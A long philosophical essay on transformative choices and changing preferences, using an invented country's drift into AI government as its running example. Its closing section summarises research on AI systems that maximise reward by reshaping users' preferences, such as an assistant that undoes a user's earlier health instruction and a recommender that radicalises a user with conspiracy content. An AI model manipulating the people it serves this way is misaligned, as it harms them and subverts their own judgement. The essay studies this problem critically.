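In an invented example, a couple value remaining childless at 5. From what parents report, they estimate a 50% chance that parenthood would be worth 20 to them, a 30% chance of 4 and a 20% chance of −15. The expected value is 10 + 1.2 − 3 = 8.2, so they should have the child.

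The result depends on whether the couple resemble the parents who supplied the evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* describes a related argument by the philosopher Sarah Moss. Suppose half of all people who go through childbirth call it miraculous, but only 10% of those who decline an epidural do. A woman who might decline one does not know that her chance is 50%. Similarly, our couple may belong to a group whose chances of the three values are 10%, 30% and 60%, which would make the expected value 2 + 1.2 − 9 = −5.8. They should have the child only if they are at least 77% confident that they belong to the luckier group, and they may not know which trait separates the groups.

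Pettigrew could reply that this is only more uncertainty, and that the couple can put a probability on belonging to each group. Paul denies that they can restrict the range of possible values and probabilities in any reasonable way. Chang answers that they can at least know that parenthood is better than being skinned alive. She is right, but they need narrower limits than that to decide whether to have a child.

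Whether people can find such limits depends on how new the experience is. Chang thinks almost no human experience, including having a child, is completely new, because people have already used the capacities it involves and can learn about it from others. Becoming a vampire may be an exception. Ismael (2019), in *Experience, Transformation, and Imagination*, also treats people's ignorance of what an experience will be like as a matter of degree, which they can reduce through imagination. She points out that chance encounters constantly change people in ways they could not have predicted. If a rational choice required someone to know in advance who she would become, hardly any choice would be rational.

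Some evidence supports the couple. Villiger cites a meta-analysis by Mathony and Messerli (2022), which found that people predict their feelings about transformative outcomes no worse than those about familiar ones. This weakens Paul's claim that imagination fails in these cases. But correctly predicting someone's later feelings doesn't show that those feelings are the right standard. The citizens of year one could correctly predict that they would be content in year thirty and still regard that contentment as part of the loss.

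### Asking people who have already changed

To estimate the utility of an experience they have not had, people rely heavily on the testimony of those who have. Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa argue in *Expecting the Unexpected* (2015) that partial knowledge of an experience is often enough to estimate its value. In their mystery box example, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it seems rational to look inside the box because everyone who does has a positive experience, although nobody can describe it.

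It would be less clearly rational if the box also changed what people count as positive. Paul makes this point about the vampires, who may be dishonest and whose desires the bite may have distorted. In a talk, *The Transformative Experience* (2014), she imagines that all your friends and relatives have become vampires and recommend it enthusiastically. The bite might have produced their agreement even if becoming a vampire was a mistake by human standards. Chang accepts that testimony may reflect a change in values, but replies that it still shows how people like you regard the experience afterwards, which is worth knowing.

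How much people's approval after an experience shows depends on whether the experience would have led them to approve even if the result were bad. Suppose the citizens of year one think there is a 50% chance that AI government is good by their present values. They interview one randomly chosen person from a country that already has it. If AI government does not affect people's values, perhaps 95% approve of it where it is good and 10% where it is bad. One favourable interview then raises the citizens' confidence from 50% to about 90%. But if AI government also leads people to like it, so that 90% approve even where it is bad, the same interview raises their confidence only to about 51%.

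An unfavourable interview would be better evidence than a favourable one. In the second case, 5% of people disapprove where AI government is good and 10% where it is bad, so one complaint lowers the citizens' confidence from 50% to about 33%. Interviewing thousands of people could show whether approval is closer to 95% or 90%, but to interpret that difference, the citizens would need to know in advance how much approval to expect from a good arrangement and from a bad one that changes people's values. They probably would not know either figure.

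Testimony about facts is more reliable for this purpose than testimony about value. A person who loves AI government can still say accurately how long patients wait for surgery, how often officials explain a decision, and whether she has attended a public meeting in the last ten years. The citizens of year one can then judge these facts by their own values, although she may no longer notice or remember what they would most want to know.

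### Values that do not depend on what an experience is like

Krister Bykvist and H. Orri Stefánsson object that many important choices do not depend mainly on what the outcome feels like. Villiger counts them among several authors who think people can often choose rationally by considering other values. Chang argues that May could know that sight would make him less dependent on others and might bring him closer to his family, even if he could not know what seeing was like. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives McKinnon's example of a trans person with severe depression. She may not know what life will be like after transitioning, but not transitioning can be bad enough to make the decision rational.

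Paul answers that the unknown part might be so good or so bad that it outweighs the rest. A couple may want to pass on their genes, but if parenthood made them miserable enough, satisfying that wish would not make up for it. Villiger defends this answer. It is plausible for choices that people make mainly for their own sake. As a general rule, however, it would let any unknown feeling block almost any decision, including one to take a job that would save many lives.

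This objection works better for public decisions than for parenthood. Citizens choosing a form of government should care about hospital deaths, the treatment of minorities and whether anyone can remove a bad ruler. They can assess these without knowing what daily life under AI government would be like. So the epistemic half of Paul's problem is less serious for a society than for a prospective parent.

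The personal half of the problem remains, because even with better information about the outcome, the citizens would still have to decide whether to use their present weights or the ones they expect to have in thirty years.

### Choices that make the chooser

Chang thinks Paul and Ullmann-Margalit both look for the transformation in the wrong place, in some event after the choice. She is more interested in cases where the choice itself changes the person. When a Hollywood plastic surgeon gives up a life of luxury to volunteer in a war zone, the decision may change who she is before she leaves. Chang holds that a person can create a new reason to take an option by committing herself to it, so rational choice involves more than discovering which option already had the better reasons behind it.

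An obvious worry is that people could justify anything by choosing it. Chang mentions G. A. Cohen's example of a Mafioso who would gain a reason to shoot his enemy in the kneecaps by deciding to do it. She replies that the power to create reasons has limits, which follow from a wider theory of where reasons come from.

If she is right, a person who commits herself to a new life need not have the experience before judging whether she chose well, because her commitment is part of what makes it the right life for her. A nation might do something similar when it adopts a constitution after a long public debate. But a nation that drifts into government by AI systems through thirty years of separate administrative transfers makes no such commitment, because those transfers do not amount to a decision by its citizens to become a people governed that way. Even a deliberate vote commits only those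 who took part and accept the result, though it can legally bind the rest.

### Trial periods

Ullmann-Margalit suggests that people can sometimes make a big decision manageable by dividing it into small, reversible steps. A couple can live together before they marry, and a professor with an offer from abroad can teach there for a term before moving. This is sensible advice, and governments often follow it when they test a policy in a few towns.

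But a trial can change the people who take part in it. Paul points out that some choices only seem reversible, because a person can undo the action without undoing its effect on her. Someone who lives abroad for a year may no longer feel at home when she returns. The change may also come entirely from small steps. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example of love, no single smile, coffee or dinner is transformative, but after decades together a couple may have become people they could not have imagined at the start.

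Suppose the invented country tries AI government in three stages, and its citizens can cancel any of them. Each stage adds 3 units of value through convenience. By the citizens' values in year one, the loss of control subtracts 2 in the first stage, 4 in the second and 6 in the third, because the later stages cover more important decisions. They would reject all three as a package, since they would gain 9 and lose 12. If their values stayed the same, they would accept the first stage and stop. But suppose living through each stage halves how much they care about control. The loss of control then subtracts only 2 in the second stage and 1.5 in the third, so they accept both.

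Nobody deceived these citizens, and every trial succeeded by the standards of the people who judged it. Yet the citizens ended up with an arrangement they would have rejected at the start. The trials would have revealed only mistakes that people object to whatever their values.

The country could instead let outsiders judge the trial. If it tested AI government in ten towns for five years, people elsewhere would largely keep their old values but wouldn't know what living under it is like. The residents would know, but their values might have shifted. Asking both groups would be useful, especially if the country had written down beforehand what would count as failure. If the two groups disagreed, the country would still have to decide whether the residents had learned something or merely got used to AI government.

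### When other people make the choice

Paul's couple choose for themselves, and so does the human who accepts Dracula's offer. Ullmann-Margalit excludes officials' decisions that mainly affect others, such as a statesman's decision to go to war, and events that transform people without their choosing, such as a draft. A political transition can involve both. If 60% of the invented country had voted for AI government in year one, the other 40% would have been in much the same position as conscripts, and citizens born later would have had no vote.

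Whether people chose an experience may also alter its effect on them. Chang notes that a violent fistfight may transform someone who did not choose it but be routine for a cage fighter, and that military training may change volunteers and conscripts differently. Citizens who voted for AI government might come to see it as their own achievement. Those who voted against it might adapt with resentment or withdraw from politics, yet a survey in year thirty could count both groups as content.

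Defenders of the transition could reply that governments often transform people without their consent. Compulsory schooling changes what children want, and few adults think it wrong for that reason. But good schooling leaves children better able to question what they were taught and whether they should have had to go to school. A defender of AI government would have to show that it similarly leaves people who never chose it better able to question it.

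## Weighing the preferences people had against those they acquire

Most philosophical work on whether to decide by present or later values concerns a single person. Pettigrew (2018) begins *Choosing for Changing Selves* with his long indecision about adopting a child. He valued time with his friends and disliked the thought of having less. But he had watched some of them become parents and come to prefer time with their children, and he knew the same might happen to him.

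### Possible rules

The simplest rule is that only present preferences count. In *Subjectivism about Future Reasons or The Guise of Caring*, Shemmer describes philosophers who hold that current desires are the only fundamental source of reasons. They can still advise people to plan ahead, since most people now want their later selves to be content. Derek Parfit objected that the reasons people will have later already seem to have authority. In one of Pettigrew's examples, a pension scheme offers Erik a trip to a theme park when he is ninety if he pays an extra £50 now. Erik loves frightening rides but probably won't at ninety, so his present taste is a poor reason to pay.

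A rule that counts only later preferences gives the right answer for Erik, but it makes present values too easy to abandon. Someone in an oppressive society can campaign against the oppression or learn to approve of it. If approving would make her very content, then under this rule she should learn to approve.

Counting past, present and future preferences equally can still rank acquiescing to oppression above campaigning against it. Suppose an oppressed woman would always rate a campaigner's life at 6. She has always rated a life of acquiescence at 2, but would rate it at 18 once she approved of the oppression. Acquiescence then averages (2 + 2 + 18) / 3, or about 7.3, compared with 6 for campaigning. Pettigrew calls this kind of conclusion monstrous in some cases.

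Another suggestion is to ask which preferences a person would prefer to have. This helps Giang, another of Pettigrew's characters, who values seriousness above everything but wishes he cared a little more for fun. Pettigrew replies that the suggestion lets such wishes override everything else a person wants. Such wishes can also change along with the rest of a person's values. In year one, a citizen may dread becoming someone who doesn't care about self-government, but by year thirty she may be glad to have become that person.

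Pettigrew's own view is that all of a person's preferences can count, but with different weights. The effect of the weights is easiest to see if the invented country holds its referendum in year thirty after all. In year one, people rated human government 10 and AI government 4. Now they rate them 3 and 9. If the earlier ratings get weight w and the later ones get 1 − w, the scores are:

- human government: 10w + 3(1 − w) = 3 + 7w
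- AI government: 4w + 9(1 − w) = 9 − 5w

The scores are equal when w is 0.5. The country should restore human government if the earlier ratings get more weight than that, and should not if they get less. The turning point is one half because both groups prefer their favourite by 6 points. If the later citizens rated AI government at only 5, the turning point would be one quarter, so even a modest weight on the earlier ratings could favour restoring human government.

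### Desires that people have outgrown

Many philosophers would set w at zero. Richard Brandt thought it would be strange for someone to decide what to do for himself partly because of what he wanted ten years ago. R. M. Hare wanted to be an engine driver as a small boy, and imagined being offered the job when he was about to start a doctorate in Greek literature. It is hard to believe that his boyhood ambition should carry any weight in that decision.

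Parfit's own case is harder to dismiss. When he was young, he most wanted to be a poet, and he wanted this whether or not he would go on wanting it. Many other desires are conditional. A person who plans to have curry on Friday, for example, usually wants it only if she will still feel like it then. Because Parfit's desire had no such condition, it did not stop applying by its own terms when he lost it. The citizens of year one may likewise have wanted self-government for their country whether or not later citizens cared about it.

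Brandt also discussed a case he credited to Parfit and James Griffin. In Pettigrew's version, a lifelong atheist called Bill has always valued facing death without religious comfort. On his deathbed he is terrified and wants a priest. If past values count for nothing, it seems he should call one, which many people find hard to accept. Pettigrew thinks the case proves less than it appears to, because Bill may still hold his old values and be giving in to temptation. He contrasts Bill with Brenda, an atheist in good health who is converted by Michelangelo's *Pietà*. Soon afterwards she is fatally injured in a car accident, and few people would object to her calling a priest as she dies.

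Pettigrew finds a better argument for giving weight to past values in what people owe to others. Roshni's grandmother worked long hours to pay for Roshni's mother's schooling, and later gave up her own pastimes to teach Roshni. She hoped that Roshni would go to university, but she has since died. If Roshni is leaning slightly against going, it seems reasonable for her to let her grandmother's wish tip the balance. Pettigrew compares Roshni with Blandine, who spent years preparing for a life in music and then suddenly lost interest in it. The schoolwork she did for her music has earned her a place to study physics. He concludes that Blandine may give some weight to the values of the earlier selves who made those sacrifices, and he also defends a principle under which people are sometimes obliged to do so.

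Unlike Roshni's grandmother, Blandine gave up her wish. Pettigrew replies that a person is like a group of successive selves, and that Blandine's earlier self, like the grandmother, ceased to exist still holding her values. Readers who think of Blandine as one person who changed her mind need not accept this. Her earlier view also seems to have less claim on her if she learned that it was wrong than if her tastes simply changed.

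The comparison with Roshni fits a country better if its preferences changed mainly because new citizens replaced those who died. Citizens who died still wanting self-government never withdrew that wish, and later citizens may owe them a lot, perhaps including the hospitals that the AI systems now run. Citizens who lived through the change and now prefer AI government can withdraw their earlier wish themselves, unless they bound themselves beforehand, as patients do with advance medical directives.

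### Rating each life by the people who lead it

Krister Bykvist's *Prudence for Changing Selves* (2006) examines choices that determine the preferences a person will later have. In his example, you know that if you marry you will prefer being single, and that if you stay single you will prefer being married. You will regret either choice, so asking which one you will be happy to have made doesn't help. Bykvist argues that how you would have felt about a life you never led is irrelevant to what you prudently ought to do.

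We can add numbers to his example. If you marry, you will rate marriage 6 and single life 8. If you stay single, you will rate single life 3 and marriage 5. Rated by the preferences you would have while living it, married life gets 6 and single life gets 3, so marriage is the better choice, as long as your present preferences don't favour single life too strongly. If you marry, you will envy single people, even though you would have rated your own life lower if you had stayed single.

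Pettigrew uses a similar principle, and combines it with uncertainty and with the person's past and present values. His formula for the value of an act a is:

V(a) = Σₛ P(s given a) × Σᵢ αₛᵢ × Uₛᵢ(a)

Here s is a possible course of events, including how the person's values develop, and P(s given a) is the probability she now gives s if she does a. Uₛᵢ(a) is how highly her self at time i in s rates the outcome. αₛᵢ is the weight of that self, and the weights within each s add up to 1. The formula uses only her present probabilities because, if she is rational, they already reflect what she knows about her past and future beliefs.

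In Pettigrew's main example, Aneri must choose between becoming a police officer and becoming a conservation officer. She now rates police work 3 and conservation 5. If she joins the police, she will come to value conformity and rate police work 10. If she chooses conservation, her values won't change. Suppose we ignore her past and give her present self weight α and her future self weight 1 − α. Police work then scores 3α + 10(1 − α) and conservation scores 5, so she should join the police if α is below 5/7.

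The formula gives a different result from the referendum calculation when applied to the invented country in year one. If the citizens keep human government, they will presumably keep their values and rate it 10 in both years, so it scores 10 whatever the weights. If they switch, AI government scores 9 − 5w, which is never more than 9, so they should refuse at any weight. The later citizens' rating of 3 for human government is not counted, because nobody would come to hold that opinion in a country that had kept human government.

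By year thirty, the country's history includes both sets of ratings whatever it decides next, so the referendum calculation applies as long as values do not shift again after the vote. If w is 0.3, human government scores 5.1 and AI government 7.5. Under the same rule, then, the citizens should not switch in year one, but if they have switched anyway, they should not switch back in year thirty.

The verdict can also depend on how much detail people use to describe the options. In one of Pettigrew's examples, a man considers adopting a girl. At every stage he rates being her parent at 2 overall and not adopting her at 1, so he values adoption more. But his ratings of raising an introvert and raising an extrovert change as he learns which she is likely to be. When he describes these as separate outcomes and gives each self equal weight, the value of adoption falls to 0. Pettigrew proposes describing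 outcomes in enough detail to cover everything any past, present or possible future self cares about. For a country, that would require the citizens of year one to list concerns that nobody has yet developed.

### Where the weights come from

Pettigrew thinks rationality puts few limits on the weights. To help people choose them, he borrows Parfit's idea that the connections between a person's selves often matter more than the fact that they belong to the same person. A self might deserve more weight because the present self has benefited from its sacrifices or shares its memories, beliefs, or values.

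In a story by Parfit, a young Russian nobleman with socialist ideals will inherit large estates. He signs a document that will give the land to the peasants and that only his wife can cancel. He makes her promise not to cancel it, even if he asks her to. Later he loses his ideals and asks. People can usually release others from promises made to them, but Parfit thinks she should still refuse because the older man, having lost his ideals, is in an ethically important sense a different person from the one to whom she made the promise.

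Giving less weight to selves with distant values also limits how much a system can gain by changing people's preferences. Suppose AI government led people to rate it 20 instead of 9. With equal weights on the earlier and later selves, it would score 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 20 = 12 in year one and beat human government's 10. A system could then be chosen because it makes people like it more. Under Pettigrew's proposal, the later selves get less weight as their ratings move away from the present ones. If their weight fell to 0.3, AI government would score 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 20 = 8.8, which is below 10, so the citizens should refuse it.

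However, the proposal treats moral progress in the same way. A slaveholder deciding whether to read abolitionist pamphlets may foresee that they would change his values completely. Under the proposal, the more thoroughly they would convert him, the less weight he should give to the person he would become. Shared values measure similarity, and a later self can be very different because it is wiser. Pettigrew allows that we might give zero weight to selves with impermissible values. That would handle this case, but only by again using a moral principle to correct the slaveholder's preferences. Long chains of small changes are also a problem, because each self may resemble the next while the first and last have little in common.

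### Putting both ratings on one scale

All of these calculations assume that a 9 from the later citizens means as much as a 9 from the earlier ones. Decision theorists usually measure how much someone values an outcome by the risks she would take to get it. This shows how her ratings compare with one another, but it doesn't fix the zero point or the size of a unit, much as the same temperature can be given in Celsius or Fahrenheit. R. A. Briggs argued that there may be no common scale even for two selves of one person.

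The choice of scale can change the verdict. If we double the later ratings in the referendum example to 6 and 18, the turning point rises from one half to two thirds. Adding 5 to both later ratings instead does not move the turning point, because it helps both options equally. In year one, however, the options lead to different later selves, so the addition can change which option wins. AI government then scores 14 − 10w and beats human government whenever w is below 0.4, although it could not win at any weight before the addition.

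One proposed remedy rates each person's worst outcome 0 and their best outcome 1. Pettigrew objects with the case of Michael, who keeps imagining worse possibilities. Each new worst possibility becomes his 0, which raises his rating for a lemon ice cream even though he doesn't want it any more than before. The economist John Harsanyi proposed that one person could rank other people's situations by imagining being each of them. But if L. A. Paul is right about transformative experience, people cannot do this for the selves they most need to compare.

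Pettigrew's solution is to compare intervals. A citizen who lived through the change might judge that her opinion of AI government has risen by as much as she used to prefer a good local school to a bad one. Two suitable comparisons of this kind are enough to put her earlier and later ratings on one scale. This is reasonable to ask of someone with a good memory, but people often misremember how strongly they once felt, especially after thirty years. For citizens born after year one, the comparison is between different people.

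### "I'll be glad I did it"

People often decide to do something because they expect to be glad afterwards. Harman (2009), in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, argues that this reasoning does not work in general, though it seems sound when someone on a sofa is considering going for a run. In one of her cases, a young woman is deciding whether to become pregnant. If she has a baby now, she will love the child and be glad she did not wait, since waiting would have meant never having that child. Even so, perhaps she should wait. In another case, parents could treat their baby's deafness but decline because the child will probably grow up glad to be deaf.

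On Harman's view, loving someone makes it reasonable to be glad that they exist and are as they are, even if a different choice would have been better. The later gladness is therefore poor evidence about the choice. In *Transformative Experiences and Reliance on Moral Testimony*, Harman (2015) considers a related worry that parents who are asked whether parenthood is worthwhile may reflect on how glad they are that their children exist, and so answer a different question.

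Pettigrew agrees with Harman that the young woman should wait, but he thinks the reasoning is faulty even in the case of the run, because it ignores what the person wants now and compares the wrong things. Suppose you currently have no preference between a bleak novel and a cheerful one. After reading the bleak one, you would rate it 2 and the cheerful one 1. After reading the cheerful one, you would rate it 9 and the bleak one 5. You will be glad of your choice either way, but you should read the cheerful one, because the 9 you would give it after reading it is higher than the 2 you would give the bleak one after reading that.

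This is too harsh on the runner. She has probably run before, her values will not change in an hour, and she knows that if she watched a film instead, she would wish she had gone out. Her gladness is a reliable sign that the run serves what she already cares about. The reasoning becomes unreliable when the choice itself produces the gladness, as it does with the baby.

A politician who promises in year one that people will be glad of AI government may well be right, but people might also be glad of human government if they kept it, so the promise gives no reason to prefer either option. Many citizens of year thirty will have partners and children they would not have had if the country had taken another path. They can reasonably be glad that history went as it did and still think the citizens of year one chose badly.

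### Better off "as judged by themselves"

Governments face the same difficulty when they influence people's choices for the people's own good. A nudge changes how people encounter a choice without removing any options, for example by enrolling workers in a pension unless they opt out. Cass Sunstein and the economist Richard Thaler, who popularized the idea, say that nudges should make people better off "as judged by themselves". The phrase is meant to stop officials from imposing their own idea of a good life.

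In 2019, Paul and Sunstein raised a problem for this test. As Pettigrew explains it, a nudge may lead someone into an experience that changes her values. She then approves of the nudge, but only because her values have changed.

Opposite policies can then pass the test. Suppose two regions of the invented country introduce different defaults. In the north, an AI system handles each citizen's dealings with the state unless she asks for a human official. In the south, an official handles them unless she asks for the system. Northerners come to value speed, and southerners come to value being known by name. Five years later, 85% of people in each region say their default made them better off. Both policies pass, so a third region can't use the test to choose between them. An official there who prefers AI systems could choose the northern policy and truthfully say that people will approve.

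Requiring people's approval beforehand would prevent this, but it would also rule out any policy whose benefits people can appreciate only afterwards. A stricter test would require approval both before and after. When the two judgements agree, nobody needs to choose weights or find a common scale. If citizens would welcome the northern default now and still welcome it in five years, the government has a good case for it. The stricter test gives no guidance when people's judgements reverse, as they do in the invented country.

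Pettigrew proposes replacing the test with one based on his weighted account. Suppose people in the third region now rate the official 6 and the AI system 5. After five years with the official they would rate it 7, and after five years with the system they would rate it 9. With weight w on the present ratings and 1 − w on the later ones, the official scores 7 − w and the system scores 9 − 4w, so the system scores higher if w is below two thirds. When Aneri chooses a career, she sets the weights for her own life. Here someone in the government would have to set them for everyone else, although Sunstein and Thaler's phrase was supposed to leave that judgement to the people affected. The government could ask citizens what weights they would choose, but living under either default might change their answer too.

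## Formal models in which preferences depend on the situation

The citizens of the invented country tried AI government in three stages, and each stage changed how they judged the next. Philosophers, economists and computer scientists have built more general models of this process, including some in which an AI system causes the change.

### Gandhi and the pill

The blogger Scott Alexander (2012), in *Fences on a slippery (snowy) slope*, imagines someone offering Gandhi $1 million to take a pill that would turn him into an unstoppable murderer. Gandhi refuses because he is a pacifist and knows people would die. Then he hears of another $1 million offer, for a pill that would make him only 1% less reluctant to kill. A man with 99% of Gandhi's reluctance is still very unlikely to hurt anyone, and the money could save lives if he gave it to charity. Gandhi accepts, and then he gets the same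 offer again.

The original Gandhi might be willing to take five pills and no more. But after five pills, he has only 95% of his original reluctance to kill. He still doesn't want to become a murderer, but falling to 90% bothers him less than it would have at the start. If every version of Gandhi is comfortable with becoming 5% more willing to kill, he will keep taking pills until he becomes a murderer, which the original Gandhi refused to do.

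As an invented example, suppose the stages are numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on, and a person at stage n rates stage m at 2d − d², where d = m − n. Her own stage always scores 0. One step forward scores 2 − 1 = 1, two steps forward score 4 − 4 = 0, and three steps forward score 6 − 9 = −3. One step back scores −2 − 1 = −3. So she would like to move a little further, but dislikes moving far forward or going back at all.

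At every stage she approves of the next step and does not want to return. Yet at stage 0 she rejects stage 3, and she rejects stage 10 far more strongly, rating it at 20 − 100 = −80. Once she has reached stage 10, she rates the start at −20 − 100 = −120. The first three steps are worth +1, −1 and −3 when she judges them all from the start, but +1 each when she judges each one just before taking it.

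If she foresees all this and knows that she won't be able to stop, she should refuse even the first step when three or more stages lie ahead, although she would have liked stage 1. Alexander suggests a fence instead. Gandhi could swear to take only five pills, or give his most valuable possessions to a friend who will destroy them if he takes a sixth. At stage 1 she would also want a fence, but she would put it at stage 2. The fence therefore has to bind her before she starts, and it helps if someone who isn't taking the pills enforces it.

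### Approved steps that never run in a circle

An economist could conclude that the same person is making steady progress, since she regards every move as an improvement and never wants to undo one. Carl Christian von Weizsäcker's *Freedom, Wealth and Adaptive Preferences* (2013) sets out conditions under which the steps a person approves of can serve as a measure of progress.

Welfare economists judge an economic system by how well it satisfies people's preferences. If the system also shapes those preferences, von Weizsäcker writes, the economists are like someone measuring a table with a stick whose length depends on the table. He thinks this is why economists such as Stigler and Becker kept assuming that preferences are fixed. But the stick could still be useful if they knew how its length changed, so he proposes a law for how preferences change.

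In his model, people choose between baskets of goods. The preferences induced by a basket are the ones a person ends up with if she keeps consuming it. In the simplest version, which he calls the classroom model, preferences adjust in one period, so today's preferences are the ones yesterday's basket induced. An improving sequence is a finite series of baskets in which the person prefers each basket to the one before it, according to the preferences the earlier basket induced. The person who moves from stage 0 to stages 1, 2 and 3 follows such a sequence.

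Von Weizsäcker calls preferences adaptive if, for any two baskets x and y, a person who prefers y to x with the preferences induced by x also prefers y to x with the preferences induced by y. The same must hold for liking y at least as much as x. In his example, someone living in Berlin would rather live in Paris. If her preferences are adaptive, she will still prefer Paris after moving there. He uses "adaptive" for a tendency to favour one's present situation, with fixed preferences as a special case. Most philosophers use "adaptive preference" for a wish shaped by limited options, usually as a criticism.

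His Theorem 1A covers the classroom model with two goods and assumes three things about preferences:

- Continuity: a small enough change in the baskets or in the person's preferences does not reverse a strict preference.
- Non-satiation: the person always prefers a basket that has more of every good.
- Regularity: take any basket and draw the curve of all baskets that she likes exactly as much, once for each of two different sets of preferences. The two curves either coincide or meet only at that basket.

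Under these assumptions, if preferences are adaptive, no improving sequence returns to its starting point. Von Weizsäcker (2014), in *Adaptive Preferences and Institutional Stability*, also states the converse, that preferences are adaptive if no improving sequence returns to its starting point. The 2013 draft derives the converse under the further condition that a person's long-run purchases on a given budget do not depend on her initial preferences. A fixed function V then ranks the baskets, and V(y) is greater than V(x) when an improving sequence leads from x to y.

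If a series of steps that a person approves of could lead back to where she started, her approval would be poor evidence of progress. The person in Bykvist's example always prefers the marital status she doesn't have, so she could marry and divorce for the rest of her life, approve of every change, and make no progress. Her preferences are not adaptive in von Weizsäcker's sense, because she stops preferring marriage once she has it.

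The full proof is difficult because it has to derive a fact about sequences of any length from a property of pairs. Von Weizsäcker also gives a short proof that relies on a stronger assumption. It assumes that we can put a number on how well off a person is with each basket under each set of preferences, and that for any basket this number is highest when she has the preferences the basket induces, because people are happiest once they have got used to what they have. Each step in an improving sequence raises her number, since she prefers the new basket. Her preferences then adjust to it, which raises the number again or leaves it unchanged. The number therefore keeps rising, so she can never return to the start, where it was lower.

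The stage example fits this proof after a small adjustment. Adding the same amount to every score a person gives at one stage doesn't affect her comparisons, so we can add 2n to each score she gives at stage n. She then rates stage m at 2m − (m − n)². For any given m, this score is highest when she is at stage m herself (n = m). She begins at 0. Moving to stage 1 raises her score to 1, and getting used to it raises the score to 2. Moving to stage 2 raises it to 3, and getting used to that raises it to 4. Someone who has settled at stage m scores 2m.

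Without further assumptions, adaptive preferences can still lead someone back to where she started. Von Weizsäcker gives a case with three baskets. Someone used to A ranks them B, A, C from best to worst. Someone used to B ranks them C, B, A, and someone used to C ranks them A, C, B. Anyone who moves to a basket she prefers goes on preferring it to the one she left, so these preferences are adaptive. But someone who starts with A moves to B, then to C, and then back to A.

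### Whether approved steps amount to progress

On the adjusted scale, the person who has settled at stage 10 scores 20, up from 0 at the start. But the person at the start still rates stage 3 at 6 − 9 = −3, below the 0 she gives her own stage. Von Weizsäcker's result rules out a return to the start by approved steps, but it gives her no reason to accept where those steps lead. The same applies to Gandhi, whose slide towards murder also never returns to an earlier stage.

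The result also holds when the steps lead in the opposite direction. Suppose another pill makes people gentler, and a person at stage n rates stage m at −2d − d². She approves of every step down the scale and never wants to go back up. Her preferences are adaptive too, so we can't use the absence of circles to distinguish a pill that makes people pacifists from one that makes them murderers.

To treat improving sequences as progress, von Weizsäcker adds the Improvement Axiom. Under this axiom, people who expect improving sequences never to return to the start prefer such a sequence to staying where they are, even though they know it will change their preferences. He considers this a weak assumption that fits everyday behaviour, and says it is the only point at which his theory compares different preferences.

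The axiom is plausible for someone who expects her income to rise and her tastes to become more expensive. But it doesn't hold for Gandhi, who would rather remain a pacifist than take a hundred pills, or for a person at stage 0 who would have to go on to stage 3. They know their later selves would approve of each step, but they don't accept that approval as a reason to begin. Adopting the axiom in effect settles the dispute between the earlier and later standpoints in favour of the later one.

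Von Weizsäcker expects voters with adaptive preferences to favour the status quo, which he thinks leads to stagnation. In a market, by contrast, entrepreneurs can go ahead with a project that most people would have rejected, and people may agree that it was an improvement once they are used to it. This describes many successful products, but it would also describe a company that introduced AI government against the wishes of the majority and waited for citizens to come to like it.

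### An AI system that changes the preferences it serves

In the pill and basket models, preferences change as a by-product of what people accept or consume. An AI system could also change people's preferences because this makes its task easier.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, describe Alice, a woman with health problems who asks her AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. Suppose its developers trained the assistant to maximise her future satisfaction, and it learned in training that soothing people's worries about their health satisfies them more than urging them to eat well. It will then support Alice's unhealthy eating, and she will be content, though the earlier Alice might have found this horrifying.

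Computer scientists often model such a system as a Markov decision process. This has a set of states, a set of actions, the probability that each action will lead to each next state, and a reward function that scores every step. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and the best policy has the highest expected total reward. Carroll and colleagues extend this to a dynamic-reward Markov decision process, which consists of:

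- a set of states of the world, s;
- a set of cognitive states of the person, θ, which include her preferences, beliefs, emotions and anything else that affects how she evaluates what happens;
- a set of actions for the system, a;
- transition probabilities T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), which give the chance that an action will lead to the next state of the world s′ and the next cognitive state θ′;
- a reward function for each θ, which scores every step as a person in that cognitive state would.

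An ordinary Markov decision process has a single reward function, so it is clear which policy is best. In Carroll and colleagues' model, the system's actions can change the person's reward function, and two of her reward functions may assign different rewards to the same step. They call the problem normatively ambiguous when no policy is best under all the reward functions she could come to have. The designer then has to choose which of those reward functions to judge policies by.

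In their main example, a system can either show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them makes him a conspiracy theorist, and doing nothing after that returns him to normal. Bob rates each step of being shown conspiracy theories at −100 before he changes and at +100 once he is a conspiracy theorist. Doing nothing counts as 0 here. If the system shows him conspiracy theories for ten steps, the total is −100 + 9 × 100 = 800 when each step is scored by the preferences he has as it begins, and −1,000 when all ten are scored by his original preferences.

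Carroll and colleagues point out that a different story with the same mathematical structure can make the influence look desirable. Suppose the system gives Bob piano lessons, which he hates at first and comes to love, though he loses interest if they stop. Many people would now side with the later Bob, even if it seemed obvious in the first story that the original Bob was right. The numbers are the same in both stories, so a designer who had only the numbers could not tell them apart.

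### Eight objectives and their faults

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that a designer could give the system. The main difference between them is whose preferences score its actions.

| Objective | Whose preferences judge | Main fault |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each moment | Rewards changing her into someone easier to satisfy |
| Final reward | The person's at the end | Ignores every earlier objection to being changed |
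| Initial reward | The person's at the start | Can lock her in, or make her later self miserable |
| Natural shifts reward | Those she would have had at each moment without the system | Gives up on improving them, and can still reward unwanted influence |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each moment, but the system may not alter how they develop | Often permits little except doing nothing |
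| Myopic reward | The person's now, for the next step only | Can still reward influence, and makes the system less capable |
| Privileged reward | One set that the designer considers correct | Somebody has to choose it, and serving it can lead her away from it |
| ParetoUD | All those she could come to have | Often permits only doing nothing |

Recommender systems that learn from clicks come close to the real-time objective, because a click reflects what the user wants at that moment. Under this objective, the system's best choice depends heavily on how many steps of reward it adds up. In Bob's case, two steps of conspiracies give −100 + 100 = 0, which is no better than doing nothing. Over three or more steps, changing him gives a higher total.

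Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for cases in which one action changes the person and she cannot change back. If her average reward per step after the change would be higher than the best average she could have without it, then over a long enough period every policy that maximises real-time reward changes her. For example, suppose she would average 6 per step as she is and 7 after the change, and her objection at the time of the change subtracts 50 from the total once. The higher average makes up for that loss after 50 steps. A stronger objection that subtracted 5,000 would delay this to 5,000 steps but not prevent it.

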